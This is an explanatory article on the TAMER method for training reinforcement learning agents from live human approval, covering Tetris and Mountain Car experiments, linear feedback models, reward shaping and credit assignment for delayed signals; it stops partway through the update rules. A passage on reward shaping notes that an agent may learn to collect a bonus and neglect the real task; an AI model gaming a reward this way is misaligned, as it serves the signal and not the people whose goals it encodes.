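# The TAMER framework: learning a model of human feedback and acting on it

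## Teaching an agent by approval and disapproval

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method for teaching a computer program a task through live approval and disapproval. A person watches the program work and occasionally signals that what it just did was good or bad. The program learns to predict those signals, and at each step it does whatever it predicts the person will approve of most. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced the method in 2008 and developed it over the following years.

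A typical early training session used Tetris, the puzzle game in which shapes of four squares fall one at a time onto a pile. A row without gaps disappears, and the game ends when the pile passes the top. The program plays while a volunteer watches. As each shape falls, the volunteer judges where the previous one landed and presses "p" for good, "n" for bad, or nothing. Pressing a key several times makes the judgment stronger. After some practice, the real session takes about fifteen minutes. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reports on nine people who did this, at least a quarter of whom could not program. The trainers were not told how the program learned, but they were given two tips. One was to press "n" at anything that belonged to a pattern they disliked. The other was that if the program kept failing to do something they wanted, they should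 praise it sparingly until it did, and then heavily.

The keyboard is incidental. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework*, describe a robotics exhibition where visitors trained the same kind of player with a handheld presentation remote. A spoken "yes" or "no" would also do, as long as software can turn it into a number. That number is the human feedback, h. (The original papers call it "human reinforcement" or "human reward".)

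### States, actions and rewards

Most of TAMER's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program is the *agent*. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. In Tetris, the state is the board plus the falling piece. The Tetris-learning programs of the time, including TAMER, chose the piece's final resting place from a list of legal ones as their action, rather than a single move left or right. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, so a Tetris policy determines where to place any piece on any board.

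The usual mathematical description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has six parts: the set S of states, the set A of actions, a transition function T, a distribution D of starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't also depend on earlier history. In Tetris, the placement determines the new board, and only the next shape is random, drawn with equal probability from seven types.

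The *reward function* gives a number for each action in each state. For Tetris a programmer might write a function that pays one point per cleared row. A reward of this sort, which a programmed function computes, is *environment reward*. An ordinary reinforcement learner does not simply grab the largest reward on offer at the moment. It tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

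return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Suppose one placement clears a row now and leads to nothing over the next two moves, while another clears nothing now but sets up a four-row clear two moves later. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, so the agent should choose the second. Below γ = 0.5, the first is worth more. An agent with γ = 0 is *myopic*, meaning it considers only the immediate reward, so the second placement is worth nothing to it.

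Future rewards depend on chance and on the agent's later actions, so the agent has to estimate them. A *value function* gives the expected return. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. In Tetris, Q would be the expected discounted number of rows cleared after a certain placement on a certain board. An agent chooses *greedily* when it always takes the action with the highest predicted value. A greedy agent isn't necessarily myopic. If it uses values computed with γ = 0.9, it still looks ahead, because those values include future rewards.

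Tasks also differ in whether they end. Tetris is *episodic* because each game ends when the pile passes the top, and the rewards in the next game have nothing to do with how the last one went. A *continuing* task has no such break. Tetris would be continuing if an overfull board emptied itself and the agent kept collecting reward, with every later point still counting for or against earlier placements.

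*Supervised regression*, an idea from outside reinforcement learning, fits a function to examples that pair an input with a number, so that the function can predict the number for new inputs. For a Tetris trainer's feedback, the input might be a few measurements of how a placement changes the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of covered holes, and the number is the total of the trainer's key presses. Prediction for new inputs is essential because a trainer can comment on only a tiny fraction of the possible states, even in a lifetime. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) uses a board of 10 by 20 cells and notes that the number of Tetris states exceeds 2 to the power of the number of cells, or 2²⁰⁰ for this board.

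### The interactive shaping problem

In 2009, a year after their first TAMER algorithm, Knox and Stone formally stated the problem that TAMER addresses. They first called it the Shaping problem and later the interactive shaping problem. An agent faces a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and must choose an action in each. A human trainer watches the agent and understands some measure of performance. The agent occasionally receives a positive or negative number h₁, h₂, … that correlates with the trainer's opinion of its recent actions. The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, as judged by that measure, from this input alone.

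This description includes no environment reward. Knox and Stone write the setting as MDP\R, a Markov decision process without its reward function, a notation they took from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. They removed R because a reward function, together with the rest of the MDP, already determines which policies are best, and they wanted the trainer to have full control over that.

The agent does not see the measure of performance, called the *task objective*. In the Tetris study, the experimenters ranked the trainers' agents by total score over ten games, but the learning algorithm never received that total. A person training a household robot might have no explicit score, only a sense of what good behavior looks like. *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, a short statement of the problem on the project's website, explains that the formal version still assumes a measure fixed in advance because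 nobody could compare two shaping algorithms without one.

So the agent needs another goal, one it can compute from the feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the learning objective and point out that it creates two levels of success, since an agent can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to come to her and gives positive feedback for every movement in her direction. In some settings, the robot will behave wrongly if its learning objective is to collect as much positive feedback as possible over time, even though that objective sounds reasonable. The designer has to pick a learning objective that, combined with the feedback people actually give, leads to the behavior the trainer wants. Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*, likewise defines a solution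 to interactive shaping as a mapping from human feedback to an objective worth maximizing.

Feedback given as a single number tells an agent little. A person can convey more by telling the agent what to do in certain conditions, or by taking the controls and showing it. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, compare the three methods and argue that feedback requires the least from the teacher. Someone who cannot fly a simulated helicopter can still tell good flying from bad, and a robot may have more joints than any remote control could handle. A trainer may know that a move was poor without being able to explain why, which makes advice hard to give. Most advice-taking systems at the time also required the teacher to write in a scripting or programming language. The claim that judging takes less mental effort than demonstrating is plausible,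 but Knox and Stone offered it as an intuition and did not measure it.

A second motive was to reduce the time and damage involved in learning. A program that learns from scratch may need hundreds or thousands of attempts, and faster processors do not help when each attempt happens in the physical world. A robot car that acts ten times a second takes the same time to gather ten thousand samples however fast its processor is, and it should avoid crashing while it does so. If a person already knows roughly what good driving is, a few minutes of feedback might prevent many crashes. However, the agent's performance then depends on what the trainer knows and manages to convey.

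### Two meanings of "shaping"

The word "shaping" has two meanings in this literature, and Knox and Stone use the older one, which comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a study of animal training, says the term first appeared in Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". In shaping, the trainer rewards successive approximations of a target behavior, gradually asking for more, because the full behavior might never occur by accident. Zoos have used the procedure to get antelopes to walk into crates and chimpanzees to give blood samples. A Tetris trainer shapes in Skinner's sense by first approving of any placement that leaves no hole, and later only of those that also keep the pile low. The same placement can therefore earn approval early in training and disapproval later.

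In reinforcement learning the word more often means a bonus that a designer adds to the environment reward to speed up learning. A Tetris programmer who pays one point per row might add a fraction of a point for a flat surface, since flat surfaces tend to lead to cleared rows. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the bonus and neglects the rows. The standard treatment is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They showed that the best policy stays the same if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

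F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function that scores states, such as a measure of flatness. The agent gains when it moves to a higher-scoring state and pays when it drops back. With γ = 1 the bonuses around any closed loop of states add up to exactly zero, so there is nothing to gain from going in circles. Bonuses without this form carry no such guarantee, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to them.

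TAMER does not shape in this second sense, because it uses no environment reward to which it could add. The approval that human trainers give also need not sum to zero when the agent goes around a loop and returns to the state where it started.

### Earlier systems, and what TAMER changed

Other researchers had let people reward learning agents before TAMER. One example is Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world that started in 1990. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes how they let the agent speak on its own initiative in the Living Room, a busy public space. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other, commenting on the mood of the room or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted some of the community's existing gestures as weaker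 signals, a hug as approval and a spank as disapproval. It applied each signal to its current action, and the learning algorithm then passed some of it back to earlier states and actions, as it would with any reward.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave twenty signals or fewer. One user, who evidently loved a local word game called "roll calls", gave 594, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for that user with probability 0.99. Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed this to changes in the users rather than a failure to learn. Tastes drifted, novelty wore off, and people who were content with Cobot's behavior stopped rewarding it. Average reward, the usual measure of performance in reinforcement learning,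 was a poor one here because human feedback changes with boredom and satisfaction, while an ordinary reward function does not.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), and stored an estimate for each state-action pair in a table. The reward at each step was the human's signal plus an environment reward, and the robot tried to maximize the discounted total. The user study found that people used the reward signal both to judge what the robot had done and to steer what it would do next. Thomaz and Breazeal then gave the robot a way to take such guidance, and a second study showed significant improvements in learning. People's use of rewards for guidance is a problem for systems that treat every signal as feedback on past behavior,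 as TAMER does.

Cobot and the kitchen robot both treated human feedback as reward, and their algorithms looked for behavior that would earn the most reward over time, with a discount factor γ above zero. The 2008 paper that named TAMER (the T stands for "Training" there and "Teaching" in a later paper) differed in two ways. First, the agent uses supervised regression to build an explicit feedback model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback for action a in state s. Second, the agent chooses the available action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up predictions over time, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. After the trainer leaves, the agent can use the model to keep choosing actions the trainer would have approved of.

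Setting γ = 0 would be a terrible choice for a reward like "one point per cleared row", since the agent would have no reason to make moves that only help it clear rows later. Knox and Stone thought it reasonable for human feedback because a trainer has already looked ahead. In checkers, a programmed reward might stay at zero until someone wins, and the learner must then work out which moves deserved credit. A person watching can object at once to a move that will cause trouble later, even if no piece is lost. If feedback is this kind of judgment, it already accounts for long-term consequences, and the agent doesn't need to calculate them. This assumes that the trainer is paying attention and can tell a good move from a bad one soon after it happens. Knox and Stone expected that the method might need changes for tasks where the trainer can't see some of the behavior or where its results take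 time to show.

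## How a TAMER agent learns a model of feedback and acts on it

TAMER ignores later feedback because it assumes that the trainer considers an action's long-term effects when judging it and gives that judgment soon after the action. If both assumptions hold, the agent can treat each feedback signal as a judgment of something it has just done.

An ordinary reinforcement learner can't do this, because any earlier action may have contributed to a reward. Working out which ones did is the problem of *credit assignment*. In 2009 Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes this problem. In Tetris, for example, the trainer can approve of a column left open for a four-row clear while the agent is still building around it. Because people need time to react, TAMER has to spread a signal over several recent actions in fast tasks. In a slow game like Tetris, it can assign each signal to the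 placement the trainer was judging.

A TAMER agent learns from the trainer's feedback by supervised regression. Each action the agent takes becomes a training example, with the state and action (s, a) as the input and the trainer's feedback, a number h, as the label. Knox and Stone posit a function H(s, a), the feedback this trainer would give for any action in any state, and the agent tries to approximate H from these examples.

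Both premises can fail. If a trainer presses "p" only when a row disappears, the feedback works like a reward of one point per row, and an agent that considers only the next signal will learn to complete rows when it can but not to prepare for them. If the trainer notices a covered hole three pieces late and presses "n" then, the agent lowers its prediction for a more recent placement, which may have been good.

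### The learning loop

The general algorithm that Knox and Stone published in 2009 leaves the type of model open. In their own experiments they used a linear model, the simplest choice. The programmer picks a list of *features*, numbers f₁, f₂, … that describe a state and an action, and the model gives each feature a weight:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

Learning means adjusting the weights. The program starts by creating the model with a *step size* α, which sets how far one piece of feedback can move it. It then repeats this loop at every time step:

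1. Read h, the total of the trainer's signals since the previous time step.
2. If h is zero, skip to step 5.
3. Compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), where s and a are the previous state and action.
4. Use the error to update the model.
5. Observe the new state.
6. Compute Ĥ for every available action and pick the action with the highest value.
7. Store that action's features, take the action and wait for the next time step.

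For a linear model, the update in step 4 changes each weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × fᵢ(s, a)

This is *gradient descent*, a standard way to reduce an error in small steps. The slope of half the squared error, ½(h − Ĥ)², with respect to the weight wᵢ is −(h − Ĥ)fᵢ, and moving the weight a little in the opposite direction gives the rule above. If the trainer's feedback was more positive than the model predicted, the error is positive, and the weights of the features that were present go up. A feature with the value zero didn't contribute to the prediction, so its weight doesn't change.

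The model could also be a neural network, with backpropagation (the usual way of computing these slopes through several layers) in place of the linear rule. Knox and Stone say that any model must accept examples one at a time and cope with a trainer whose standards change, and that it should generalize to states and actions the trainer has never commented on. They point out that models that already work in reinforcement learning tend to meet the first two requirements, which makes them good candidates.

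### The 2008 Tetris agent

The first TAMER agent, which Knox and Stone built for Tetris in 2008, describes an action only by how the action changes the board. It has no features for "put the piece on the left" or "rotate it once".

The program measures a board by the heights of its ten columns, the height of the tallest column, the nine height differences between neighboring columns, and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. (The paper counts 22 features but lists only these 21.) To evaluate a placement, the program computes how the board would look with the piece in place, any full rows removed and the next piece not yet on screen. It measures that board, subtracts the measurements of the present board, and feeds the differences, which Knox and Stone call *delta-features*, into the linear model. It evaluates every legal placement this way and picks the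 one with the highest predicted feedback, choosing at random if several tie. All weights start at zero, so at first every placement ties and the agent plays randomly.

An example with two of the features shows how the agent generalizes. Suppose the agent's first placement raises the tallest column by 1 and creates 2 holes, and the trainer presses "n" twice, so h = −2. The model predicted 0, so the error is −2. With α = 0.01, the weight for height becomes 0.01 × (−2) × 1 = −0.02, and the weight for holes becomes 0.01 × (−2) × 2 = −0.04. The model now predicts negative feedback for any placement that makes a hole, even on boards the agent has never seen.

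It also predicts disapproval for raising the tallest column, which the trainer may not have minded. The agent can't tell from a single number which part of the move was bad, so it needs later feedback to find out. If the trainer twice gives +1 to a placement that raises the tallest column by 1 without making holes, the weight for height rises from −0.02 to about −0.01 and then to roughly zero, while the weight for holes stays at −0.04.

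To see the result of a placement before making it, the agent needs a model of the environment, the transition function T. In Tetris this is easy because the program can ignore the random choice of the next piece. When an action can have several outcomes, Knox and Stone suggest averaging the features of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. They also expected that an agent without a given transition function could learn one, and that small errors in it would do little harm because the agent looks only one step ahead. The agent uses this one-step look to find out what an action does to the board. This is not planning, because the agent adds no later feedback to its prediction.

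The timing differs slightly from the general loop because the trainer watches a piece land during one time step and responds during the next, while another piece is already falling. The agent therefore chooses its next placement before it receives feedback on the last one, and it may repeat a bad move once before the first "n" takes effect.

### Why silence changes nothing

Step 2 of the loop skips the update when h is zero. Knox and Stone give two reasons not to learn from silence, although it could reasonably mean that the trainer saw nothing remarkable in the move. The trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because the agent already plays well enough. In supervised learning terms, the action is then an unlabeled example, so the agent has no label to fit.

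Suppose an agent has a separate prediction for each of two actions, 0.75 for the one the trainer prefers and 0.3 for the other, and α is 0.5. The trainer is satisfied and leaves the room. If silence counted as a label of zero, each use of the preferred action would halve its prediction, first to 0.375 and then to about 0.19. After two moves the agent would switch to the worse action, even though the trainer had given no negative feedback. Under the skip rule, the predictions don't change, and the agent keeps choosing the preferred action.

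An agent that learns only when feedback arrives learns nothing from a trainer who stays silent on purpose, for example to show that a move was only passable. Knox and Stone did not apply this rule everywhere. In VI-TAMER, the later variant that plans ahead with the learned feedback model as its reward function, they give every new experience a label of zero and add the trainer's signals to it as they arrive. Once an experience is too old to receive more feedback, the program trains the model on it, whatever its label, so silence pulls predictions toward zero. The feedback models they used for another task in the same article learned only when feedback arrived. The treatment of silence is therefore a design choice that one has to check for each TAMER agent.

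### Why recent feedback should count more

A trainer who shapes in Skinner's sense asks for more as the agent improves, so H changes during training. Knox and Stone call it a "moving target". They had not tested this conjecture in 2009, though they built the method around it. If it is right, a model that weighted every label equally would mix the trainer's early, lenient standards with the current ones.

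Gradient descent with a constant step size avoids this automatically. Consider a single action with its own prediction, starting from zero. After n labels, the prediction is

αhₙ + α(1 − α)hₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²hₙ₋₂ + …

so each older label counts for less than the one after it. Suppose α = 0.5 and the trainer approves of a placement three times (+1 each) before deciding that the agent should now do better (−1). The prediction goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and then drops to −0.06. A plain average of the four labels would still be 0.5, and the agent would go on expecting approval.

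A step size of 0.5 is far larger than the 0.01 or less that Knox and Stone suggest in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the website that accompanies their 2009 paper. At 0.01, a label affects the model for much longer, and still has about 37 percent of its original weight after a hundred updates. The agent is then less likely to overreact to one careless key press, but it needs more feedback to adjust when the trainer's standards change.

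### The model only has to get the order right

A small step size also makes the model slow to learn. With α = 0.01, twenty approvals of +1 move a single prediction only from 0 to 0.18. Because training sessions are short, the model's predictions in many states will never get near the trainer's true values. Ĥ can therefore be quite poor at predicting the next key press.

This does not have to matter, because the agent uses Ĥ only to choose among the actions available in its present state. Knox and Stone state the ideal as a condition on order. For any state s and any two actions a₁ and a₂,

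Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

When this holds, an agent that acts greedily on Ĥ behaves exactly like one that acts greedily on H. Predictions of 0.02 and 0.01 for two actions lead to the same choice as predictions of 2 and 1. The condition only compares actions within the same state, so a trainer can be more generous on easy boards than on crowded ones, as long as the better placement on each board gets the better mark. The condition is stronger than a greedy agent needs, because only the top-ranked action affects its choice.

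The algorithm does not guarantee this condition. When predictions move slowly, they reflect how often the trainer has praised an action as well as how strongly. With α = 0.01, an action that earns +1 thirty times reaches a prediction of 0.26, while a better action that earns +2 but has come up only twice reaches 0.04. The agent will prefer the worse action and keep choosing it, so the prediction for the better one gets few chances to rise.

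Shared weights can also make the model rank actions wrongly. In the Tetris example, negative feedback about holes briefly led the model to predict worse feedback for height as well, which would put the wrong placement first on some boards. A linear model can express a given trainer's preferences only if it has the right features, and more feedback can't make up for a missing one.

### At γ = 0, the feedback model is also the value function

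With γ = 0, the return includes only the first reward. If Ĥ supplies that reward, the action-value function is Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a). Q normally also depends on the policy the agent will follow afterwards, but here it does not, because later rewards don't count.

One can see the same thing in the learning rule. Sarsa is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates Q from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, and then picks action a′ in the next state s′. Sarsa corrects its estimate by the error

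r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The middle term is the agent's own estimate of future reward, and learning from such an estimate is called *bootstrapping*. If γ = 0, this term disappears. Replacing r with h then gives the error h − Q(s, a), which is the TAMER error with Q as the model of human feedback.

Knox and Stone give a recipe for turning a working Sarsa(λ) agent into a TAMER agent. The steps are to set γ to 0, make action selection greedy, replace the reward with human feedback, skip the update when there is no feedback, set λ to 0 so that corrections are no longer passed back to earlier actions, and consider lowering the step size. The recipe is for tasks with no more than about one action per second, and it assumes that the original agent already learns well, so that its features suit the task. Knox and Stone also advise giving features roughly similar ranges, probably because the agent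 has few examples and takes small steps, and letting the trainer see what the agent is doing or intends to do, not only how the state changes.

This approach makes learning simpler. The tools for choosing features and comparing models are better developed for supervised learning than for value functions. In 2009 Knox and Stone described running a full reinforcement learning algorithm on human feedback as unnecessary computation, since H already defines a policy.

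Knox and Stone write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that a feedback model used at γ = 0 cannot represent the more general goals of a task. It can store which action to take in each state, but not what the actions are for. If a trainer teaches a robot to reach the kitchen by praising a left turn at a certain corridor, and someone then blocks the corridor, the model still recommends turning left. An agent with a map, a discount factor of 1 and a simple reward (0 for reaching the kitchen and −1 for every other step) could plan another route. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone write that this myopic approach forces the trainer to "micromanage" the agent. But they consider the myopic objective far easier to maximize, and they think designers should pick the discount factor that suits the feedback people naturally give rather than expect people to adapt.

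### Exploring through punishment

A greedy learner, which always takes the action it currently rates highest, may never discover a better one. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore usually explore, for instance by taking a random action now and then. The TAMER framework lets the designer add a similar mechanism, but Knox and Stone's own agents did not use one. In 2009 they reported that purely greedy action selection gave enough exploration in both of their test tasks, which they acknowledged was counterintuitive. Their explanation is that the trainer makes the agent explore by punishing whatever is not good enough.

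The smallest possible case has one state and two actions, A and B, each with its own prediction. Both predictions start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. The agent breaks the tie at random and takes A. The trainer wanted B and gives −1:

Ĥ(A) = 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5

B is still at 0, so it now has the higher prediction, and the agent tries it. The trainer gives +1:

Ĥ(B) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

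From here on, the agent chooses B. Its only random choice was to break the first tie. With more actions, the trainer can reject one after another until the agent tries the right one. This would be tedious in Tetris, where a piece often has dozens of legal placements, but the placements share weights, so negative feedback about one hole lowers the predictions for all the placements that make holes.

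Now suppose that A is mediocre and B is excellent. The trainer would give +1 for A and +3 for B. The agent again happens to start with A, and the trainer, reasonably enough, gives it +1:

Ĥ(A) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

The prediction for A is now higher than the prediction for B, which is still 0, so the agent takes A again. More praise moves A to 0.75 and then 0.875. The agent never tries B, so it never learns about the +3. The order of the two predictions is wrong, and no amount of honest feedback on A will correct it. Silence doesn't help either, because the agent makes no update. In this setting, the agent keeps trying new actions until the trainer praises one, because praise raises an action's prediction above the 0 of every untried action, while punishment lowers it below 0.

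The trainer can get out of the trap by punishing A even though A is acceptable. At a prediction of 0.5, one signal of −1 is enough:

Ĥ(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −0.25

The agent then tries B. With a realistic step size, the same correction takes longer. At α = 0.01, an action that has been approved thirty times needs about two dozen signals of −1, or fewer if they are stronger, before it falls below an untried action. This explains the experimenters' advice to their Tetris trainers to praise sparingly until the wanted behavior appeared and then heavily, since early praise for a passable move stops the agent from trying others.

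It also means the trainer has to know that B exists. Knox and Stone say that a designer needs some non-greedy way of choosing actions if the trainer is unaware of some actions or cannot evaluate them. A Tetris trainer who has never thought of keeping a column open for a four-row clear has no reason to punish ordinary tidy play, so the agent will probably settle into it.

### Replacing the reward

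Surveys of reward shaping often include TAMER, although the term "reward shaping" suggests adding a bonus to an existing reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes four ways a method can treat the task's reward R. It can add a term to R, replace R with a learned or generated signal, reassign R across time steps or goals, or leave R alone and guide the agent in some other way. These categories are Bahrpeyma's own, not standard terms. TAMER, which uses no R, falls under replacement. Bahrpeyma also puts the usual way of tuning language models on human preferences in this category if developers keep retraining the reward model on new judgments.

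Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding certain bonuses F to a reward R leaves the best policy unchanged, but this result doesn't apply to TAMER because TAMER discards R. Bahrpeyma accordingly gives TAMER the lowest of five grades for theoretical guarantees, which means the case for it rests mainly on experiments. The grade doesn't mean that TAMER performs badly, but no theorem guarantees that the agent will still learn the best policy for the task if the trainer's judgment is poor.

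Bahrpeyma places two other methods that learn from live human feedback in the last category, guidance that leaves the reward itself unchanged. Policy shaping, by Griffith and colleagues, treats feedback as evidence about which action is right and combines it with what the agent has learned on its own. COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats feedback as a judgment of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's current behavior.

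H replaces the reward function of a Markov decision process in TAMER, but Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that it is not an exact substitute, because a reward function still needs an algorithm to work out which behavior earns the most reward over time, while H already ranks the actions. A programmer who treated Ĥ as an ordinary reward function could give it to a standard planner with γ close to 1. The planner would run, but it would optimize a different objective, and the resulting agent could behave quite differently from a TAMER agent with the same feedback model.

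## Matching delayed feedback to the actions it was meant for

In Tetris, the agent acts less than once a second, so a trainer can judge each placement separately. Knox and Stone's second test task, Mountain Car, was much faster. In this standard reinforcement learning test, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and has to roll back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. About every 150 milliseconds, the agent chooses to accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. By the time the trainer has noticed a bad choice and pressed "n", the agent has taken several more actions.

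The basic algorithm attaches each signal to the latest action, which here would nearly always be the wrong one. Even if a signal arrives at the end of a time step, the latest action started only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for the trainer to have seen it and responded. If the car has just switched direction, a trainer who objects to a push to the left could teach it not to push to the right.

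A designer can slow down a simulation, but Knox and Stone warned in 2009 that this may change the character of the task, and it isn't possible with a real helicopter in flight. In their experience, trainers can single out an action when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. They did not study exactly where the limit lies between those speeds. In the faster tasks, the agent has to divide each feedback signal among recent actions, which requires an assumption about how long trainers take to respond.

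### How long people take to respond

For evidence on response times, Knox and Stone reproduced a figure from William Hockley's 1984 article *Analysis of Response Time Distributions in the Study of Cognitive Processes*. Hockley's participants decided whether an item belonged to a set of three, four or five items, which they either saw or held in memory. The figure shows how long one participant took to answer correctly that the item was absent, on a scale that runs up to 1.6 seconds. Larger visible sets delayed even the fastest answers, while larger memorized sets led to more slow answers but had little effect on the fastest ones.

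Knox and Stone concluded from this that no trainer can respond in less than 0.2 seconds, and they gave every shorter delay a probability of zero. Hockley's data support such a minimum better than they support any particular distribution of longer delays. His participants had to answer a question on every trial, whereas a trainer decides whether to give feedback at all and may watch a little longer first. The data also suggest that harder judgments take longer, so a single distribution for a whole task can only be approximate. Knox and Stone did not report measurements of their own trainers' delays.

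### Credit as a probability

The *delay distribution* is described by a density f(x), where the area under the curve between two times is the probability that the delay lies between them. Suppose a signal arrives now. Number the recent time steps backwards, so that step 1 is the newest, and let tᵢ be the number of seconds since step i began, with t₀ = 0. Step i then lasted from tᵢ seconds ago to tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago. If the trainer was responding to something in that step, the delay must lie between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ. The probability of this is the step's *credit*:

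cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, with x running from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

Knox and Stone treat a step as an interval rather than an instant because the chosen action affects what the trainer sees until the next step begins. The steps follow one another without gaps, so their integrals cover the whole area under the curve and the credits sum to 1. In practice, the program keeps a window of recent steps and drops any old enough to receive almost no credit.

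For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which makes all delays in that range equally likely and rules out all others. The credit of a step is then the length of its overlap with this range, divided by the range's width of 0.4 seconds. If the signal arrives at the end of a 150-millisecond step, the last four steps get these credits:

- The newest step, from 0 to 0.15 seconds ago, doesn't overlap with the range and gets 0.
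- The next one, from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago, overlaps for 0.10 seconds and gets 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The next, from 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago, lies entirely within the range and gets 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375.
- The oldest, from 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago, also gets 0.375.

The 2009 pseudocode collects key presses once per step, so it treats a press in the middle of a step as if it came at the end. A program that used the exact time of the press would assign slightly different credits. For a press halfway through a step, the four previous steps would get 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875, again starting with the newest.

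The uniform shape is a convenience. To illustrate the general idea, Knox and Stone drew a gamma distribution, gamma(2.0, 0.28), which peaks at 0.28 seconds, has a mean of 0.56 seconds and trails off slowly to the right, as response times tend to do. About 16 percent of its area lies below their 0.2-second minimum, so a program would have to shift the curve or cut off its start.

Later systems mostly kept the uniform distribution but changed its limits. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds in a grid world, a small maze where a simulated robot moves one cell at a time. The lower limit is below the minimum they had set five years earlier. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) assumed 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for a wheeled robot. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used the widest range, 0.2 to 4 seconds, for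 an agent that learned the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen.

| Task | Length of a time step | Assumed delay | Steps that share one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.15 s | 0.2–0.6 s | 3 or 4 |
| Grid world | 0.8 s | 0.15–0.4 s | 1 or 2 |
| Wheeled robot | 1.5 or 2.5 s | 0.2–0.8 s | 1 or 2 |
| Atari Bowling | about 0.05 s | 0.2–4 s | about 76 |

Dividing credit among actions hardly matters in the grid world, because about 69 percent of signals go entirely to one action if signals are equally likely to arrive at any point in a step. In Bowling, every signal covers nearly four seconds of play. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, so about three signals covered a typical step.

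### Three ways to learn from the credits

Each action's credit is the probability that the trainer meant the feedback for it. TAMER agents have used three different rules for updating the feedback model from these credits. To compare them in Mountain Car, suppose each of the four steps above has its own prediction, starting at zero, and the trainer presses "p" once, so h = +1. If the same four actions and the same press recur many times, the predictions move toward different values under each rule.

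The first rule is the one Knox and Stone published in 2009. The program multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds them up and treats the result as a single training example with the label h. The error is therefore

error = h − (c₁Ĥ₁ + c₂Ĥ₂ + c₃Ĥ₃ + c₄Ĥ₄)

where Ĥᵢ is the prediction for the action in step i. Each prediction then changes by α × error × cᵢ. Since all four start at zero and always change in proportion to their credits, they stay proportional to them, so Ĥᵢ = k × cᵢ for some number k. The error reaches zero when k times the sum of the squared credits equals 1. That sum is 0.25² + 0.375² + 0.375² = 0.34, which makes k about 2.9. The three credited steps therefore tend toward 0.73, 1.09 and 1.09.

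Under this rule, only the weighted average of the predictions has to match the signal, so no single action's prediction has to reach 1. This can keep actions from getting credit or blame just because they happened at around the same time. Suppose earlier feedback has raised the oldest action's prediction to 2.67 and the others are still at zero. The weighted average is then 0.375 × 2.67 = 1, so the error is zero and the new "p" doesn't change the other actions' predictions. If the program had judged each action separately, those predictions would have risen.

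*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) changed the rule so that each time step produces one training example, whose label combines all the signals credited to that step. Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), describes this *aggregate* rule in full. As in VI-TAMER, the labels start at zero, and each signal adds h × cᵢ to the label of every recent step. One press of "p" gives the three credited steps labels of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and the model's predictions for those steps tend toward those values.

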